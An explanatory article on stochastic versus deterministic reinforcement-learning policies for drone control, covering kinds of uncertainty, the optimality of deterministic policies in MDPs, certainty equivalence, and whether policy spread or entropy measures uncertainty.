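# Stochastic and deterministic policies under uncertainty in learned control

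## What is a stochastic policy, and what kinds of uncertainty does a controller face?

A learned controller is a trained program, usually a neural network, that reads measurements from a machine or physical process and sends commands back to it. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same input. A stochastic policy gives a probability distribution over actions, from which the controller draws one, so the same input can lead to different actions. Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, can use either type of policy.

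Writers often recommend stochastic policies for dealing with uncertainty. Botteghi, Tomasetto and Manzoni (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Partial Differential Equations*, a survey that covers the control of fluid flow, heat and similar processes, write that such policies "may be beneficial to enhance robustness in presence of uncertainty". They also list easier policy optimization and exploration during training as benefits. They give no argument or citation for the robustness claim, and they add that work in their field typically uses deterministic policies. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, makes the stronger claim that stochastic policies "represent uncertainty", but that remark concerns alignment, preference learning, language modelling and safety-sensitive exploration. For robotics and continuous control, the same passage describes deterministic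 policies as potentially efficient.

Either of these claims could be true without the other. Botteghi and colleagues claim that a controller that acts at random copes better with uncertainty, while Bista claims that the action distribution carries information about the controller's uncertainty. A policy could fly well by acting at random even if its action probabilities didn't measure its uncertainty. A policy's spread could also track its uncertainty perfectly while the random actions only made it fly worse. Botteghi and colleagues also write that modelling the environment as random can make a policy more robust. This is easy to confuse with the claim about random actions, but it concerns disturbances to the drone during training, not randomness in its commands.

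### A drone in the wind

In *Dynamic Entropy Tuning in Reinforcement Learning Low-Level Quadcopter Control*, Mahran, Gamal and El-Badawy (2025) trained controllers in simulation to keep a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, at a target point in the air. The *state* is twelve numbers: three orientation angles, three linear velocities, three angular velocities and the three components of the distance to the target. The *action* is a speed for each rotor, on a scale from −1 to 1, and the controller chooses a new action 50 times a second. After each action, the controller receives a *reward*, a number that rises as the drone gets closer to the target.

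Their simulator was deterministic. Al Tasim and Sun (2026), in *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, supply the wind. Their simulated 2.59 kg drone follows set paths through turbulence, with mean winds of 4 to 12 metres per second in the main tests, and the learned policy adds a correction to the thrust and torques that a conventional controller commands. For level flight, the reward at each step is

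r = −(horizontal error) − (vertical error) − 0.01 × (size of the correction) − 0.02 × (change in the correction) + 0.05,

where the last term rewards staying in the air. Hitting the ground or tilting too far ends the flight and costs 100.

The usual mathematical model for such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Without wind, one next state has probability 1, but in wind the same tilt and rotor speeds can leave the drone in many different places a moment later.

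The *return* is the sum of rewards over a flight, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Mahran and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so at 50 decisions a second, a reward one second ahead is weighted about 0.61 times as much as an immediate one. A bad policy can get a high return on a lucky flight, so training aims to maximize the expected return, the average over everything that might happen. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Lee (2026) explains in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that the value of a policy always averages over uncertain future transitions, and that the value of a stochastic policy also averages over the policy's own choices. Q therefore accounts for gusts whether the policy is stochastic or deterministic.

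### Writing the two policies down

A deterministic policy is a function from states to actions:

a = μ(s).

The common stochastic policy for continuous commands is Gaussian, meaning that it draws from a bell curve:

a ~ N(μ(s), σ(s)²).

Here μ(s) is the centre of the curve and σ(s), the standard deviation, is its width. A larger σ spreads the draws further from the mean, as Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*. If the network outputs a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20 for one rotor, about two thirds of that rotor's commands fall between −0.10 and 0.30, with a new draw at every step. Because a bell curve has no bounds, a draw can exceed the motor's limits, so designers often pass it through a squashing function that keeps it within them. The width may vary with the state, or training may set a single width for all states.

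As σ shrinks to zero, the Gaussian policy becomes the deterministic one. *Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (2026) treats a deterministic policy as a stochastic policy with all its probability on one action. It also cites the theorem that, under mild conditions, an MDP has at least one deterministic optimal policy.

When there are only a few possible actions, a stochastic policy can give each one its own probability, without a bell curve. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a drone on a three-dimensional grid with seven possible moves: east, west, north, south, up, down and hover. A deterministic policy assigns one move to each cell, while a stochastic policy assigns seven probabilities, one per move. Even the smallest version of the grid, with 95 cells in play, allows 7⁹⁵ deterministic policies, or roughly 10⁸⁰,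 so a controller restricted to them still has many options. All of these policies are memoryless, meaning that they use only the current observation.

### Gusts, payloads, obstacles and opponents

The drone can face at least four kinds of uncertainty, and an argument for random actions under one kind may not apply to the others.

Gusts are *environment noise*, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in outcomes that remains however well the controller's designers know the environment. Al Tasim and Sun model wind as a steady mean that changes with altitude, plus turbulent fluctuations. Part of what looks like noise to a controller without a wind estimate is ignorance that measurement can remove. A network estimates the mean wind from the last six seconds of flight data with a typical error of 0.40 metres per second, close to the lowest error the unresolved turbulence allows. The conventional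 controller strayed from its path by 1.32 metres (root-mean-square error, averaged over flights). The learned correction reduced this to 0.99 metres with its wind readings set to zero, and to 0.68 metres with the readings on. The policy had trained with the readings, so one trained without them might have done better than 0.99 metres.

A stochastic policy's random actions also make the outcome of a flight harder to predict. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) counts the policy's randomness among the sources of aleatoric uncertainty in reinforcement learning, along with random rewards and transitions.

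An unknown payload is a case of *model uncertainty*, or epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance of how the environment behaves that more data would reduce. Hanging half a kilogram under the 2.59 kg drone increases the thrust it needs to hover by 19 per cent. If the controller's model leaves out this extra mass, the drone will sink in the same way on every flight. A few seconds of flight contain enough information to correct the mistake. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) separates model uncertainty from randomness in a single drone model, using one set of terms for random disturbances to the velocities and another for an unknown force-like effect that depends on the drone's state. Because of that dependence, repeated flights through the same states could reveal the unknown effect, but they would not make the next random disturbance predictable.

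A controller may also not know part of the state, such as an obstacle its sensors have not picked up, even if it fully knows the rules of the environment. A partially observed MDP, or POMDP, models this kind of uncertainty. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) formulates drone navigation this way, with the geometry of the surroundings as part of the hidden state and a policy that maps the whole history of observations to the next action. A branch that the camera saw two seconds ago is still there after it leaves the picture, and only a controller with memory can use that information.

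Which category an uncertainty falls into depends partly on how the designer defines the state. *WAND* (2026), a system for flying quadrotors among obstacles in wind, treats the wind as hidden state because no onboard sensor measures it directly. This is reasonable because turbulence is correlated from one moment to the next, which makes it partly predictable. An unknown but constant payload can also count as hidden state. *WAND* also responds to uncertainty in a way that involves no randomness. Its reward penalises a lack of clearance on the side towards which the estimated disturbance pushes the drone, and the required clearance grows with the strength of the push.

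Finally, the drone may face an opponent, or its designer may want a guarantee for the worst case. Unlike a gust, a pursuing drone may respond to the drone's habits, and Bista notes that deterministic behaviour can be exploitable in competitive settings. In the worst-case problem, called a robust MDP, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, and judges each policy by its expected return under the least favourable member of that set rather than by an average over likely winds. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses a grid drone as a benchmark for this problem, with a wind that blows across the direction of travel.

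### Entropy as part of the goal

So far nothing has determined how wide the distribution should be. An ordinary reward pays for spread only if spread happens to improve the return. One influential approach pays for it directly, through entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

H(π(·|s)) = −E[log π(a|s)],

where π(a|s) is the probability, or the probability density, that the policy gives to action a in state s. For the grid drone, entropy runs from 0, when one move is certain, to log 7 ≈ 1.95, when all seven are equally likely. For a Gaussian command it equals ½ log(2πeσ²), which depends on the width alone and falls without limit as σ approaches zero.

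Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds this quantity to the reward. The policy maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ].

*Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) introduced the algorithm that made the objective popular in robot control, and it credits earlier work by Ziebart. The coefficient α, called the temperature, sets how much randomness counts relative to reward. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) recovers the ordinary objective as α goes to zero.

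The best policy under this objective has a simple form, and a short derivation gives it. In a given state, the policy must choose probabilities that maximise the sum over actions of π(a)[Q(a) − α log π(a)], subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, Q(a) − α log π(a) has the same value for every action. Rearranging gives

π(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a)/α).

Suppose the drone can tilt into the wind, stay level or tilt with the wind, and these actions have values of 10, 9 and 5. At α = 1, the policy chooses them with probabilities of about 73, 27 and 0.5 per cent. At α = 10, the probabilities are about 40, 36 and 24 per cent. At α = 0.1, the policy chooses an action other than tilting into the wind only about once in 22,000 decisions.

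The Q in this formula differs from the Q of the ordinary problem because it includes expected future entropy bonuses. *SACn* (2025) writes it as Q(s, a) = r + γE[V(s′)], where V(s′), the value of the next state, is the average of Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) over the policy's actions there. If two routes have equal task reward, the one through open air scores higher than the one through a narrow gap, because the policy can safely vary its commands more in open air.

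Designers often set a target entropy and let training adjust α to meet it. Mahran and colleagues give the usual target as minus the number of action dimensions. For four rotors the target is −4, which a plain Gaussian reaches with a standard deviation of about 0.09 per rotor on the scale from −1 to 1.

Four algorithms come up again and again in this literature:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a stochastic policy on its own recent actions and clips its objective to discourage any one update from changing the policy too much.
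- Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a stochastic policy for reward plus entropy, reusing stored experience and pulling the policy towards the exponential form above, as *Weighted Entropy Modification for Soft Actor-Critic* (2020) describes.
- Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains a deterministic policy by shifting its actions in the direction that raises a learned estimate of Q, and explores by adding noise to those actions during training.
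- Twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient (TD3) refines DDPG with two estimates of Q, of which it trusts the lower, and with less frequent updates to the policy.

### Random in training, random in use

Calling SAC a stochastic algorithm and TD3 a deterministic one describes how they train, not necessarily how the finished controller flies. Operators often turn off the randomness at deployment and send the mean action to the motors, and Lee warns that this is generally a different controller from the one evaluated during training. A drone trained with noisy commands may learn to keep well away from walls, partly to leave room for its own noise, and it keeps that margin after the noise is removed, whether or not it still needs it. Lee writes that a stochastic policy supplies "exploration, not a safety certificate", and advises testing the deployed version directly.

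The experiment by Mahran and colleagues depends on this distinction. They trained one policy with SAC and another with TD3 plus added noise, then ran both deterministically. When every training flight started within half a metre of the target along each axis, both learned to hover from starts inside that region. The TD3 controller crashed from a start 0.8 metres off along each horizontal axis, while the SAC controller recovered from 1.5 metres. With a larger training region, the TD3 controller crashed from the far corner, while the SAC controller recovered even from a start outside the region. Mahran and colleagues attribute SAC's advantage to the better exploration that its adjustable entropy bonus allows, but SAC and TD3 differ in other respects too, so the comparison does not isolate the bonus. Both policies ran deterministically in the test, so SAC's advantage came from training. The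 simulator had no randomness either, so the controllers did not have to handle gusts.

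## Does a random environment call for random actions?

If the drone flies in gusty air, but its designer knows the probability of every gust and its sensors report the whole state, the randomness of the wind gives the controller no reason to act at random. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, known transition probabilities and expected discounted return as the goal, at least one deterministic memoryless policy does as well as any other policy, including those that randomise or use the entire history. Grand-Clément (2026), in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, calls this the "fundamental theorem of MDPs". It holds however noisy the environment is, and a single deterministic policy can be optimal from every starting state.

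### A single choice

Suppose action A pays 10 or 0 with equal chance, while action B pays 4 for certain. A is worth 5 on average. A controller that picks A with probability p, and B otherwise, gets an average of

5p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + p,

which lies between 4 and 5 and reaches 5 only when p = 1. The controller's coin toss is independent of the one that decides A's payoff, so it can't steer the controller towards A on the occasions when A is about to pay 10. The size of the noise makes no difference either. If A paid 1,000 or −990, it would still be worth 5, and always choosing it would still give the highest average. A designer who can't afford to lose 990 has a reason to prefer B, but always choosing B is a deterministic policy too.

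The same argument works for any number of actions. In a given state, the value of a mixed action is the average of the action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

Σ π(a|s) Q(s, a) ≤ max Q(s, a).

A policy's expected value is the average of its actions' values, weighted by their probabilities, so it can't exceed the value of the best action. It equals that value only if the policy puts all its probability on the best action, or spreads it over several actions that tie for best. In the earlier example, tilting into the wind, staying level and tilting with the wind had values of 10, 9 and 5. If those numbers measure the task alone, always tilting into the wind gets 10, while choosing with the maximum-entropy probabilities gets an average of 9.71 at α = 1 and 8.43 at α = 10.

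### Many choices in a row

In flight, each action also affects where the drone will be when the controller chooses the next one, so an action that pays well now can lead to trouble later. The Bellman equation deals with this by counting the future as part of each action's value. If v(s) is the best expected return from state s, then

v(s) = max over a of E[r + γv(s′)],

where the expectation averages over everything the gusts might do to the reward r and the next state s′. Grand-Clément proves the theorem from this equation, in three steps.

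1. The equation has exactly one solution. Start with any guess at v and use the right-hand side to compute a new one. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the new ones differ by at most γd. Since γ is below 1, repeating the update shrinks the gap to zero, and every guess leads to the same v.
2. A deterministic policy achieves v. In each state, it takes an action that attains the maximum. Its expected return satisfies the same equation, so it equals v.
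3. No other policy does better. Let a rival choose one action and then stop, with γv(s′) as a final payment. However it randomises, its expected total is a weighted average of the expectations in the equation, so it is at most v(s). The same bound holds if the rival chooses H actions before it stops. The final payment then has weight γᴴ, which goes to zero as H grows, so the rival's full return is at most v(s) too.

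Memory gives the rival no advantage because the current state and action already fix the probabilities of what happens next.

One of Grand-Clément's examples shows what randomising costs over a long run. From a starting state, the first action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, while the second action has the opposite odds. The good state pays 1, the bad state pays nothing, and both lead back to the start. If a policy chooses the first action with probability x, its expected return is

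γ/(1 − γ²) × [xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)].

With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.7, always choosing the first action returns about 3.3, always choosing the second returns 1.4, and tossing a fair coin returns 2.4. The environment is least predictable at p = 0.5, where every value of x gives the same return. A random policy is therefore optimal only when the choice of action makes no difference.

Grand-Clément notes that the result also holds for a continuous range of actions, such as rotor speeds from −1 to 1, if the range includes its endpoints and the rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with the action. The result doesn't depend on a particular choice of the discount factor γ either. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation* recounts Blackwell's classical result that every finite MDP has a deterministic memoryless policy that is optimal for all discount factors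 close enough to 1. Continuous states, like the drone's real position, require further technical conditions, but one important case can be proved with a little algebra.

### Cancelling the last gust

Reduce the drone to a single number, its distance x from the target along one axis. At each step the controller commands a move u, and then a gust adds an unpredictable displacement w:

x′ = x + u + w.

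The gusts average zero and are independent of one another, and the cost at each step is x². The expected cost at the next step is

E[(x + u + w)²] = (x + u)² + Var(w).

The controller can't affect Var(w), because the gust comes after the command. It can make the other term zero by choosing u = −x, which moves the drone back by exactly its current error. Each command then cancels the previous gust, so only the newest one remains. No policy can have a lower expected cost at any later step.

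Now add noise of variance s² to the command. The expected cost becomes

Var(w) + s²

at every step. If gusts have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres and the action noise has one of 0.2 metres, the mean squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.13 square metres, and the typical error from 0.30 to 0.36 metres.

Without feedback, the effects of the gusts accumulate. If a controller does nothing or fixes all its commands in advance, the variance after 100 steps is 100 times that of one gust, and the typical error is 3 metres. Random commands that ignore the drone's position increase the typical error to about 3.6 metres. Measuring and correcting each error keeps the drone near its target, and a deterministic policy can do this well.

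Real controllers usually pay for effort too. For linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, Chen and Gunduz (2025), in *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems*, give the exact long-run price of adding noise to the best feedback. With one state and one command, it is

(B²Γ + G)s²,

where B is how far a unit of command moves the state, G is the price of a squared command, and Γ measures how much a squared error costs from now on, including the cost of correcting it. In the example above, B = 1, G = 0 and Γ = 1, which gives s² again. If squared commands cost as much as squared errors, so that G = 1, the best feedback corrects only about 62 per cent of the error at each step. Γ rises to about 1.62, and action noise then costs about 2.62s² per step.

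Action noise is in effect an extra disturbance that the controller creates. Todorov (2025), in *Equivalence of stochastic and deterministic policy gradients*, compares a system whose policy adds Gaussian noise to its commands with one whose dynamics add the same noise afterwards. The two systems move in exactly the same way. If the cost of commands is quadratic, their expected costs differ only by a constant at each step, because the noise counts as control effort only when the policy adds it. But Preiss, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator*, point out that noise in the state is a fixed property of the system, whereas the user usually chooses the noise in the actions.

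### Certainty equivalence

The best command in the example, u = −x, is the same for gusts of any size and for still air. This is a case of *certainty equivalence*, the property that a controller can plan as if each uncertain quantity were equal to its average and still choose the best action. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* credit the term to Simon (1956) and a similar, earlier result to Theil. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, gives conditions under which a decision-maker planning over several periods can ignore the uncertainty and still choose the best first action.

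The reason is visible in the algebra. Suppose that the total cost from the next step onward is qx′² plus a constant. Its expectation is

q(x + u)² + q Var(w) + constant.

The gusts add only the term q Var(w) to the cost. This term is the same for every command u, so it doesn't change the ranking of commands. After the controller picks the best command, the remaining cost is again quadratic in x, so the same argument applies to each earlier step. Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014) give the multidimensional version in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*. The noise needn't be Gaussian, as long as it averages zero and is independent from step to step.

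When part of the disturbance is predictable, the controller should use the prediction. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, describe the procedure as optimising under perfect foresight and then substituting the best forecasts for the unknown future values. If the forecast is that the next gust will push the drone 0.2 metres to the right, the controller should correct the drone's present error and move it a further 0.2 metres to the left, leaving only the forecast error.

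Certainty equivalence applies in far fewer cases than the theorem about deterministic policies. It can fail when the system has hard limits, such as limits on commands or position. Chuang and colleagues give a method for finding the states in which it still holds under such limits. In a model of a building's heating and cooling, it held over the whole operating range.

Where it fails, noise changes the best action, but that action can still be deterministic. For example, a drone's target might be half a metre from a wall, in gusts that push the drone 0.6 metres towards or away from the wall with equal chance. In still air the controller should aim at the target, but in these gusts it should aim slightly more than 0.6 metres from the wall, assuming a crash is far worse than a small miss. Aiming at a random point between 0.5 and 0.7 metres from the wall would only reintroduce some crashes.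 *WAND*'s clearance reward follows the same logic.

### Five assumptions

An argument that random actions give a better result than any deterministic memoryless policy has to drop at least one of the theorem's assumptions:

- The controller sees the whole state. If part of it is hidden, situations that need different actions can look identical to a memoryless controller.
- The designer knows the model. The theorem gives the best policy for a particular set of transition probabilities, and that policy may do badly if the probabilities are wrong.
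- The environment has no adversary. The transition probabilities stay the same whichever policy the designer chooses. Grand-Clément shows that in a robust MDP, where only the worst case counts, the best policy may need memory.
- Learning has finished. A controller that is still learning may need to try actions that look worse in order to find out what they do. *Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning* (2018) analyses linear-quadratic control with an entropy bonus for exploration. The bonus widens the distribution of actions without moving its mean, and as the bonus falls to zero the best policy becomes deterministic.
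- The goal is a single expected return. The weighted-average argument needs each action to have a value that doesn't depend on how often the policy chooses it. An entropy bonus breaks this condition on purpose, and a limit on a second quantity, such as average energy use, can also make a mixture of actions the best choice.

Adding noise to actions can be worthwhile when the controller has a second goal. Chen and Gunduz calculated how much noise raises the control cost because they wanted a controller to send messages through its movements to a receiver that watches the state. Their best policy is the ordinary feedback plus a Gaussian signal, which looks like noise to anyone who doesn't know the message. In the one-dimensional example without effort costs, a signal as strong as the gusts doubles the control cost and can carry half a bit per step.

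Even with several goals, a random environment can remove the need for a random policy. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, study problems in which no exact state has a positive probability, either at the start or at any later step. For any policy in such a problem, some deterministic memoryless policy gives the same expected return on every goal at once. Roughly, the policy can use fine details of the state instead of a coin flip. For example, a drone that needs to fly fast half the time to stay within its energy limit could do so whenever the sixth decimal place of its position is even, because gusts make that digit vary randomly.

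## Does the spread of a policy's actions measure its uncertainty?

The spread of a stochastic policy's actions is generally a misleading measure of uncertainty. Bista claims that the policy's probabilities represent uncertainty, which could be true even where random actions bring no gain. Santana similarly writes that the standard deviation σ of a Gaussian policy determines "how confidently the policy should act in each state". If so, a drone's operator could monitor σ and take over when it rises. But the width of a trained policy mostly reflects how much the choice of action matters to the reward, along with settings the designer picked for training. Neither shows how gusty the air is or how little data the controller has learned from.

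### Actions and outcomes

Lee writes the probability of a whole flight as a product:

p(flight) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) p(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) p(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

Training produces the π terms, which are distributions over actions. Environment noise and model uncertainty both concern the p terms, which are the environment's distributions over outcomes. If the weather changes, p changes immediately, but π stays the same function until someone retrains it.

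Drawing the action at random adds no information about either kind of uncertainty. *Retriever* (2026), a framework for building robot programs, treats a stochastic policy as a deterministic function with one extra input, a random number ε. For a Gaussian policy the function is

a = μ(s) + σ(s)ε.

The random number is independent of the gusts and the training data, so any information about uncertainty must be in σ(s). A controller could compute σ(s), display it to the operator and still fly on μ(s) alone. Whether σ(s) measures uncertainty depends on how training sets it.

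### The width under an entropy bonus

Under the maximum-entropy objective, the best policy is proportional to exp(Q/α). Near the best action a*, a smooth Q falls away roughly as a parabola:

Q(s, a) ≈ Q(s, a*) − k(a − a*)²,

where k says how steeply the value drops when the command misses. The policy is then proportional to exp(−k(a − a*)²/α). A bell curve with variance σ² is proportional to exp(−(a − a*)²/(2σ²)), and matching the two exponents gives

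σ² = α/(2k).

Doubling the temperature α doubles the variance of the policy's actions, and doubling the penalty k for a miss halves it. Noise and ignorance can affect the variance only if they change k or lead the designer to change α.

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which the spread of a policy's actions varies widely although nothing is uncertain. Actions range from −1 to 1, and each has one fixed result. In a "good" state, actions within 0.1 of zero earn a reward of 1 and all others earn −20. In a "bad" state, every action earns −1. With α = 1, the maximum-entropy policy puts almost all its probability on the narrow band in the good state and spreads it evenly over the whole range in the bad one. Zhang and colleagues argue that real control problems often have this structure, because only a few precise commands work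 at critical moments and all commands are about equally poor once the system is beyond recovery. An operator monitoring the entropy of such a policy on a drone would see it fall to its lowest when the drone was in danger and rise to its highest after recovery became impossible.

### Noise can leave the width alone, narrow it or widen it

Take the one-dimensional drone again, with x′ = x + u + w, a cost of x² at each step and no discounting. The best feedback cancels each error one step later, so the cost from the next step onward is x′² plus a constant. The value of a command u is therefore

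Q(x, u) = −x² − (x + u)² − Var(w) + constant.

Here k = 1, and the policy's variance is α/2. The gusts lower the whole curve without changing its shape. At α = 0.08, the standard deviation of the command is 0.2 metres in still air, and it is the same when the gusts have a standard deviation of 0.3 or 3 metres.

Now let the noise scale with the command, as it might with a worn actuator:

x′ = x + u(1 + n),

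where n averages zero and has variance s². Suppose the cost from any state is Px² plus a constant. The part of the future cost that depends on x and u is then

P[(x + u)² + s²u²].

The best mean command is u = −x/(1 + s²), which leaves a cost of Px²s²/(1 + s²). Adding the current cost x² gives P = 1 + Ps²/(1 + s²), so P = 1 + s². The coefficient of u² in the future cost is k = P(1 + s²) = (1 + s²)², and the variance is

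σ² = α/(2(1 + s²)²).

With α = 0.08 again, the standard deviation falls from 0.20 metres to 0.16 at s = 0.5, and to 0.10 at s = 1. A noisier actuator produces a narrower policy because a stray command is penalised more heavily. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Entropy Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (Diaz, Li and Zhang, 2025) gives a general formula for discounted problems, which reduces to this one when commands carry no penalty and the discount factor approaches 1.

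*Exploration versus exploitation in reinforcement learning* reaches a similar result in continuous time. If commands don't affect the size of the noise, the policy's variance is the temperature divided by the penalty on effort, however large the noise is. The more strongly commands drive the noise, the smaller the variance. The paper's interpretation is that a more random environment offers more opportunities to learn and so needs less exploration. That goes beyond the calculation, which assumes a known model and so leaves nothing to learn. The policy narrows because deviations from the best command reduce the expected reward more.

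With a different reward, noise can widen the policy. Suppose the controller makes a single move and earns a reward shaped like a bell curve around the target, so that all large misses earn almost nothing. Gusts blur this reward and flatten its peak. If the gusts have the same standard deviation as the bell curve, k falls to about 35 per cent of its still-air value, and for small α the policy's variance almost triples. This example gives the strongest support for the claim that spread represents noise, but the effect depends on the shape of the reward. An operator who sees σ rise can't tell whether the air is rougher or precision matters less.

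The spread doesn't measure model uncertainty either. The Q in the formula is the controller's estimate, and two controllers with the same estimate have the same spread, even if one learned it from ten flights and the other from ten thousand. In a state unlike any in training, the estimate is an extrapolation, and the policy will be narrow if the estimate happens to be steep and wide if it happens to be flat.

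### What sets σ in PPO

In many PPO controllers, σ doesn't depend on the state. *REFINEPPO* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a network computes the mean command from the state, while the logarithms of the standard deviations are separate learned numbers, one for each dimension of the action. A drone with four rotor commands then has four values of σ, which are the same in calm air and in a storm. *InsertAnything* (2026), a system that trains robots to insert parts, uses this arrangement so that a fluctuating force reading changes the mean command but not the amount of exploration. The entropy of such a policy is constant across states, so it is the same for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

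Training changes these numbers through the actions it samples. Before PPO's clipping, each sampled action pushes log σ in proportion to

A × [(a − μ)²/σ² − 1],

where A, the advantage, is how much better the action did than the policy's average. A good action less than one standard deviation from the mean makes σ smaller, and a good action further out makes it larger. Once the mean is close to the best action, the closest draws do best, so σ shrinks. If Q is the parabola above, the spread costs kσ² on average, and without an entropy bonus the best σ is zero, however noisy the environment. A bonus of weight β for the entropy of each action would stop the decline at σ² = β/(2k), with k averaged over the states that the controller visits.

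PPO can also shrink σ too early, so a policy can have a small σ without having found the best action. In *PPO-CMA*, Hämäläinen, Babadi and colleagues (2018) tested PPO on a task with two action dimensions and a reward of −(a₁² + a₂²). The variance collapsed before the mean had reached the best action, which slowed further progress. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) still list this premature collapse among PPO's known technical problems.

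Some designers set σ on a schedule instead of having the policy learn it. According to Hämäläinen and colleagues, the most impressive results in the original PPO paper's simulated robot tasks came from a variance that decreased linearly on a hand-tuned schedule. *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) lowers σ from 0.5 to 0.05 over 50 training iterations. σ in that system therefore reflects how far training has progressed rather than anything about the environment.

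### Entropy as a warning of unfamiliar inputs

A signal can be useful without measuring uncertainty exactly, as long as it tends to rise in situations the controller can't handle well. Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) tested entropy as such a signal in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*. They reasoned that training lowers a policy's entropy in the states it visits, so a state with high entropy is probably new. They trained 40 PPO policies on four levels of CoinRun, a platform game that generates its levels automatically, and kept the 8 that reached the maximum return. They compared these policies' entropy on the training levels with their entropy on newly generated ones.

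The measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar state gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. The fully trained policies had a median AUC of 0.63, with a range of 0.52 to 0.76. Three detectors that used only the game images and not the policy had medians between 0.65 and 0.69. Snapshots of the policies taken after their first update had the highest median, 0.74.

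Sedlmeier and colleagues conclude that policy entropy is highly competitive with the other detectors, but this is true only of the early snapshots. After one update, a policy has learned very little about which actions are good, so its entropy can hardly reflect confidence gained in training. Entropy fell during training, as they expected, but it became worse at detecting unfamiliar levels. They suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and later keeps those that help it play. A designer could store the early snapshot and use it as a separate detector, but the operator would then be monitoring a different network from the one that flies. The test also counts every new level as unfamiliar, including parts that a good policy can handle, so some of the low entropy readings may have been justified.

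In *Energy-Based Transfer for Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found a clearer failure of entropy. They trained a "teacher" policy to reach goals in one room of a small grid world, then changed the task so that either the goal could appear in a different room or a locked door blocked the way. The teacher's entropy did not meaningfully separate familiar states from unfamiliar ones.

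One reason is how a network with discrete actions computes probabilities. It gives each action a raw score, takes the exponentials of the scores and divides them by their sum, which removes the overall level of the scores. Scores of 10, 9 and 5 therefore give the same probabilities, and the same entropy, as scores of 2, 1 and −3. Deng and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials, which is 10.3 in the first case and 2.3 in the second. They show that, near convergence, training tends to raise this quantity in the states the policy visits. The quantity separated the two groups better than entropy did, and better still after extra training that lowered it on examples of unfamiliar states. Without that extra training, it is not guaranteed to be low in states the policy has never seen.

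Entropy remains popular because it takes very little computation. *Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (2026) uses it to decide when a learning agent should ask a vision-language model for advice, and cites Sedlmeier and colleagues in support. This use is more plausible during training than in a finished controller, because an agent that is still learning often has high entropy in states where it hasn't yet found a good action. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) pairs the entropy of a robot's planned actions with a separate detector of novel observations, so it doesn't rely on entropy to detect them. Its robots learn from demonstrations, so spread can also come from demonstrators choosing different actions.

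### Measuring environment noise

An ordinary critic, the network that estimates Q, predicts only the average return. A *distributional critic* predicts the whole distribution of returns after each action. If Z(s, a) is the random return, the critic learns from the relation

Z(s, a) = r + γZ(s′, a′),

where the two sides have the same distribution. The textbook by Bista covers two common designs: C51, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible returns, and quantile methods, which estimate the returns that mark off given fractions of the outcomes.

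The earlier choice between action A, a gamble on 10 or 0, and action B, a sure 4, shows how a policy's spread differs from that of a distributional critic's predictions. At α = 1, a maximum-entropy policy chooses A about 73 per cent of the time. It would choose A just as often if A always gave 5, but the critic's predicted distribution for A would change from two spikes, at 0 and 10, to a single spike at 5.

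A critic's predicted distribution of returns doesn't include the uncertainty that comes from gaps in its training data. In a gale, a critic trained in light winds may predict a narrow range of returns centred on the wrong value.

### Measuring model uncertainty

For that, designers often train several networks on the same task from different random starting points, a method called an *ensemble*. The networks' predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and to diverge where they are scarce. If network i predicts the drone's next position with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the variance of the combined prediction is

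average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

The first term estimates environment noise, and the second measures model uncertainty. Suppose five networks each predict a gust effect with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, so the first term is 0.09. At ordinary speeds their means agree to within a centimetre or two, so the second term is close to zero. At a speed beyond any in the training data, their means might be −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3 and 0.6 metres, which would make the second term 0.18, twice the first.

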